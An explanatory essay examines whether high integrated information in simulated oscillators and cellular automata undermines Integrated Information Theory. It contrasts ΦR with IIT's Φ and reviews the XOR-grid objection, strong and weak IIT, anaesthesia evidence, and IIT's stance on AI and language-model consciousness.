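Integrated information is high in some simulated oscillator networks and cellular automata. This suggests a quick argument against IIT: these models are not conscious, so integrated information must measure complexity rather than consciousness.

The argument assumes that the models lack consciousness and that ΦR is the quantity IIT equates with it. The conclusion also treats complexity and consciousness as alternatives, but a measure could be related to both, and IIT itself grew out of the idea that consciousness depends on a kind of complexity in the brain.

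### Consciousness in the models

Few people would call 256 simulated oscillators conscious. A supporter of IIT can agree, because the theory applies to physical systems and the only physical system here is the computer running the simulation. The ΦR of the simulated oscillators has no bearing on whether the computer is conscious.

The answer could change if someone built a cellular automaton out of physical components, with a separate circuit for each cell. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, according to IIT, all matter belongs to some substrate of consciousness at any given time, although most of these substrates have only minimal experiences. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore reply that the physical automaton is conscious to some degree, and a critic can only appeal to intuition in response.

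### How IIT's Φ differs from ΦR

The main weakness of the argument is that ΦR is not IIT's Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory, in which the calculation first identifies which sets of units are conscious and then works out how much consciousness each has.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, describe the first stage. It starts from what a system would do in every possible state, with all states weighted equally. These probabilities determine which past state and which next state the system's current state specifies most strongly. The next step is to cut connections between parts of the system and see how much weaker this specification becomes. For the next state, the loss is

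φe = p × log2(p / p′)

where p is the probability of that state given the current one, and p′ is its probability after the cut. If a cut lowers the probability from 1 to 1/4, the loss is 2. A similar formula applies to the past state, and the smaller of the two losses counts. The system's value is the loss at its weakest cut. A set of units is a substrate of consciousness if its value is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it. The second stage adds up the integrated information in the cause-effect relations among the parts of that set, and the total is IIT's Φ.

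Φ and ΦR even use different notions of information. Marshall and his co-authors describe four deterministic units whose current state has an information value of 4 about the next state. If one unit enters the expected state only 60% of the time, the value falls to 1.95, because the formula multiplies by the probability of a single outcome. Mutual information, which ΦR uses, would fall only from 4 bits to about 3.03, provided that no two states of the original system lead to the same next state.

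| | ΦR in the 2022 study | IIT's Φ |
|---|---|---|
| States | Those the system visits, weighted by how often it visits them | All possible states, weighted equally |
| Scale | Chosen by the researcher | Whichever gives the highest value |
| Time | Average over the whole record | Current state only |
| Object | Variables in a model or recording | The physical substrate |

The scale of analysis includes the size of the units, the length of a time step and what counts as a state. The researchers chose these for the oscillators, but to calculate IIT's Φ they would have to search all possible combinations for the one that maximizes integrated information.

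### A grid of inactive logic gates

The two measures diverge completely in a large grid of logic gates that are all switched off. The example grew out of an objection that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. Aaronson described a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. Under an earlier definition of Φ, its integrated information is half of all the information it contains, so a large enough system would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. Yet CD and DVD players use a similar calculation to correct errors. He concluded that a high Φ cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

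Tononi accepted that such systems are conscious. He argued, in a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious, and that the relationships that matter exist "whether the elements are on or off". Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 100 times as many gates would have about ten times the Φ.

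An XOR gate stays off if all its inputs are off, so a grid that starts with every gate off never changes. Its ΦR is therefore zero, as it is for oscillator communities whose bits stay constant. IIT's Φ can still be high because it depends on what the gates would do in all the other states.

This makes the grid a better test of IIT than the 2022 simulations, since it concerns the theory's own quantity. Whether it refutes the theory depends on what counts as evidence. Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by established facts about the brain, not by common sense. His example was the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but seems poorly wired for integration. Removing it hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson objected that Tononi was relying on common sense too, because the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that nobody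 can detect. If scientists may take it as a fact that the cerebellum is unconscious, they may do the same for the grid. Aaronson also compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice, and so doesn't measure what people mean by heat.

Barrett and colleagues, who include four of the 2022 study's six authors, offer a different defence. They argue that Φ describes a single moment and consciousness has several dimensions, so a high Φ does not simply mean more consciousness. They suggest looking at average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex the cause-effect structure is. An inactive grid would score high only on average Φ. It would experience an empty space in which nothing ever happens, with no sense of time.

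This makes the grid less of a problem for IIT, but it calls into question IIT 4.0's claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues themselves conclude that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. They also concede that it remains counterintuitive for the grid to be conscious at all. The defence works best for a grid that is switched off. If the grid received changing inputs, its contents would vary too, and only its regular wiring would still count against a rich experience.

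### Strong and weak IIT

Some researchers use the theory's ideas without accepting that every grid or automaton has some form of consciousness. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, call this approach weak IIT. Researchers who take it look for measures of brain activity that help to explain aspects of consciousness, and so far the approach applies only to nervous systems. Strong IIT, by contrast, identifies consciousness with maximal integrated information in any physical system.

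The argument for weak IIT starts from the unity and variety of experience, which Tononi pointed out in 2004. Different brain regions process an experience's colours, shapes and sounds. If these regions produce one experience together, their activity should be statistically interdependent. To support so many different experiences, the brain should also pass through many different states. Strong IIT requires only that those states be possible, while weak IIT requires the brain to enter them, which is why empirical Φ measures suit weak IIT better.

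The argument from the simulations does not affect weak IIT, which makes no claims about oscillators or automata. But this also makes weak IIT harder to test, because no result from outside the brain can count against it, and researchers can attribute conflicting results from the brain to their choice of measure.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, object that weak IIT discards too much. IIT derives its mathematics from properties assumed to be true of every experience. They consider it arbitrary to keep information and integration but drop the others, such as the requirement that information exist for the system itself. Without that requirement, information could mean an encoded message, and someone would have to explain what reads it.

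Leung and Tsuchiya propose splitting weak IIT in two. "Aspirational-IIT" stays as close to the theory's framework as practical measurement allows, so that its results can support or undermine the theory. "IIT-inspired" work borrows general ideas from IIT and develops independently. They place most empirical Φ measures in the aspirational group, but they doubt that information decomposition uses the same notion of integration as IIT. ΦR comes from information decomposition, so it is unclear how much researchers could learn about the theory from a result about ΦR.

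Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau had already criticised supporters of IIT for confusing its strong and weak versions. In *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* (2020), they discuss the claim that the cerebellum and large parts of the neocortex are not essential for any conscious experience. In their view, the confusion led some researchers to define the neural correlates of consciousness (the brain activity that accompanies it) in ways that contradict their own earlier definitions. Separating the two versions, as Mediano and colleagues propose, helps with this problem only if researchers also stop presenting evidence for weak IIT as evidence for strong IIT.

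### Evidence from brains

The most successful measure inspired by IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). When people are conscious, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or looks much the same everywhere. PCI counts the distinct patterns in a binary version of the response and compares that number with what random data would produce at the same level of activity. It reliably separates conscious from unconscious states, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries.

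PCI is nevertheless very different from IIT's Φ. A response could contain many patterns, and so score high, without spreading far. A pulse at one site is also nothing like putting the brain into every possible state. Barrett and colleagues note that the results fit weak IIT equally well. The results arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

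Empirical Φ measures have given mixed results on the theory's prediction that Φ falls under anaesthesia. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* reports that, in healthy volunteers under different anaesthetics, estimated Φ tended to rise and fall with the power and connectivity of the EEG, and decreased consistently only in the alpha band, one range of brain-wave frequencies. *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* reports that integrated information increased in rats under propofol and sevoflurane. The results in fruit flies were closer to the prediction. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, found that system-level Φ, calculated for small sets of recording channels, fell significantly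 under anaesthesia in 12 of 13 flies.

ΦR itself has performed fairly well. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, used functional MRI, an indirect measure of brain activity, to study 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. They divided the brain into 454 regions and calculated ΦR for all 102,831 pairs. In some pairs, ΦR was lower both in the patients and under anaesthesia, and rose again when the volunteers recovered. Most of the regions involved belong to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or remember the past. ΦR increased between some other regions, but it decreased overall, and the decreases held up better than the increases when the researchers changed their methods.

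Whole-minus-sum Φ gave the opposite result in the same scans, as its only changes common to anaesthesia and brain injury were increases. Redundancy could explain the conflict, because φ equals ΦR minus redundancy for a pair of regions. In an invented example, if ΦR falls from 0.5 to 0.4 bits while redundancy falls from 0.6 to 0.3, φ rises from −0.1 to 0.1 even though less information is integrated.

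The decrease occurs with more than one drug and in more than one species. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports that average ΦR fell under anaesthesia in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, except in mice given a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane. This study also averaged ΦR over pairs of regions, so neither study measured the integrated information of the whole brain.

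A lower ΦR may also reflect a loss of contact with the outside world rather than a loss of consciousness. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their unresponsive volunteers may still have been conscious, since researchers have found dreaming in up to 27% of anaesthesia cases.

### Proxies, not approximations

The rat study describes its measures as approximations to IIT's Φ. Barrett and colleagues reject this description. For one quantity to approximate another, both must be well defined, and it must be possible to put a limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path, because physicists can work out how far its answer is from the more accurate one given by general relativity. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is only a proxy for living standards. It contains useful information about them, but no formula connects the two.

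IIT's Φ is not well defined for brains. The calculation requires the probability of each next state given only the present state, at every possible scale. At the scales researchers normally use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, and the theory does not specify what to assume about them. The theory also requires equal weights for all possible states, which is impossible for continuous quantities, such as a neuron's voltage, when they have no definite limits.

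Measures such as PCI and ΦR can therefore only be proxies. According to Barrett and colleagues, they reflect at most two of the six properties of experience on which IIT is based. A supporter of IIT can dismiss high ΦR in oscillators because ΦR is not IIT's Φ, but cannot then treat lower ΦR under anaesthesia as direct evidence for IIT's Φ.

### From brains to other systems

A proxy can work well in brains and still provide little information about other systems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ΦR is high in 90% of scans of waking brains and 10% of scans of anaesthetised ones. A high value is then nine times as likely if the person is awake, so it would raise the chance that they are awake from 50% before the scan to 90%.

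Now suppose that an unfamiliar system has a 1% chance of being conscious. The 10% figure comes from anaesthetised brains, so it does not apply here. The calculation instead requires the rate of high ΦR among unconscious systems of this kind. If 60% of them have high ΦR, compared with 90% of conscious ones, a high value is only 1.5 times as likely in a conscious system and raises the probability of consciousness from 1% to about 1.5%. Using the ratio of nine from the brain scans would wrongly give about 8%.

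If the oscillators and automata in the 2022 simulations are not conscious, they are examples of high ΦR without consciousness. They are therefore a reason not to treat high ΦR as a sign of consciousness in an arbitrary system, but they do not refute IIT.

### Computers and language models

Under IIT, whether an AI is conscious depends on its physical hardware. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a simple computer that exactly simulates another system, and concluded that the two can behave identically without having the same experience. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that this is because a computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure, whatever software it runs, although a silicon brain with the right structure could be conscious. Murray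 Shanahan, a co-author of the 2022 study, had earlier criticised this position in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Shanahan, Mediano and Rosas later worked on *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which applies ΦID to language models. It found that synergy dominates in the middle layers of trained models and redundancy in the early and late layers. Disrupting the most synergistic components damaged performance on mathematics problems more than disrupting redundant or random ones. The study measured synergy that persists from one step to the next, not ΦR or IIT's Φ, and does not claim that language models are conscious. As Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, its results concern pairs of components, so they do not show how much information a model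 integrates as a whole.
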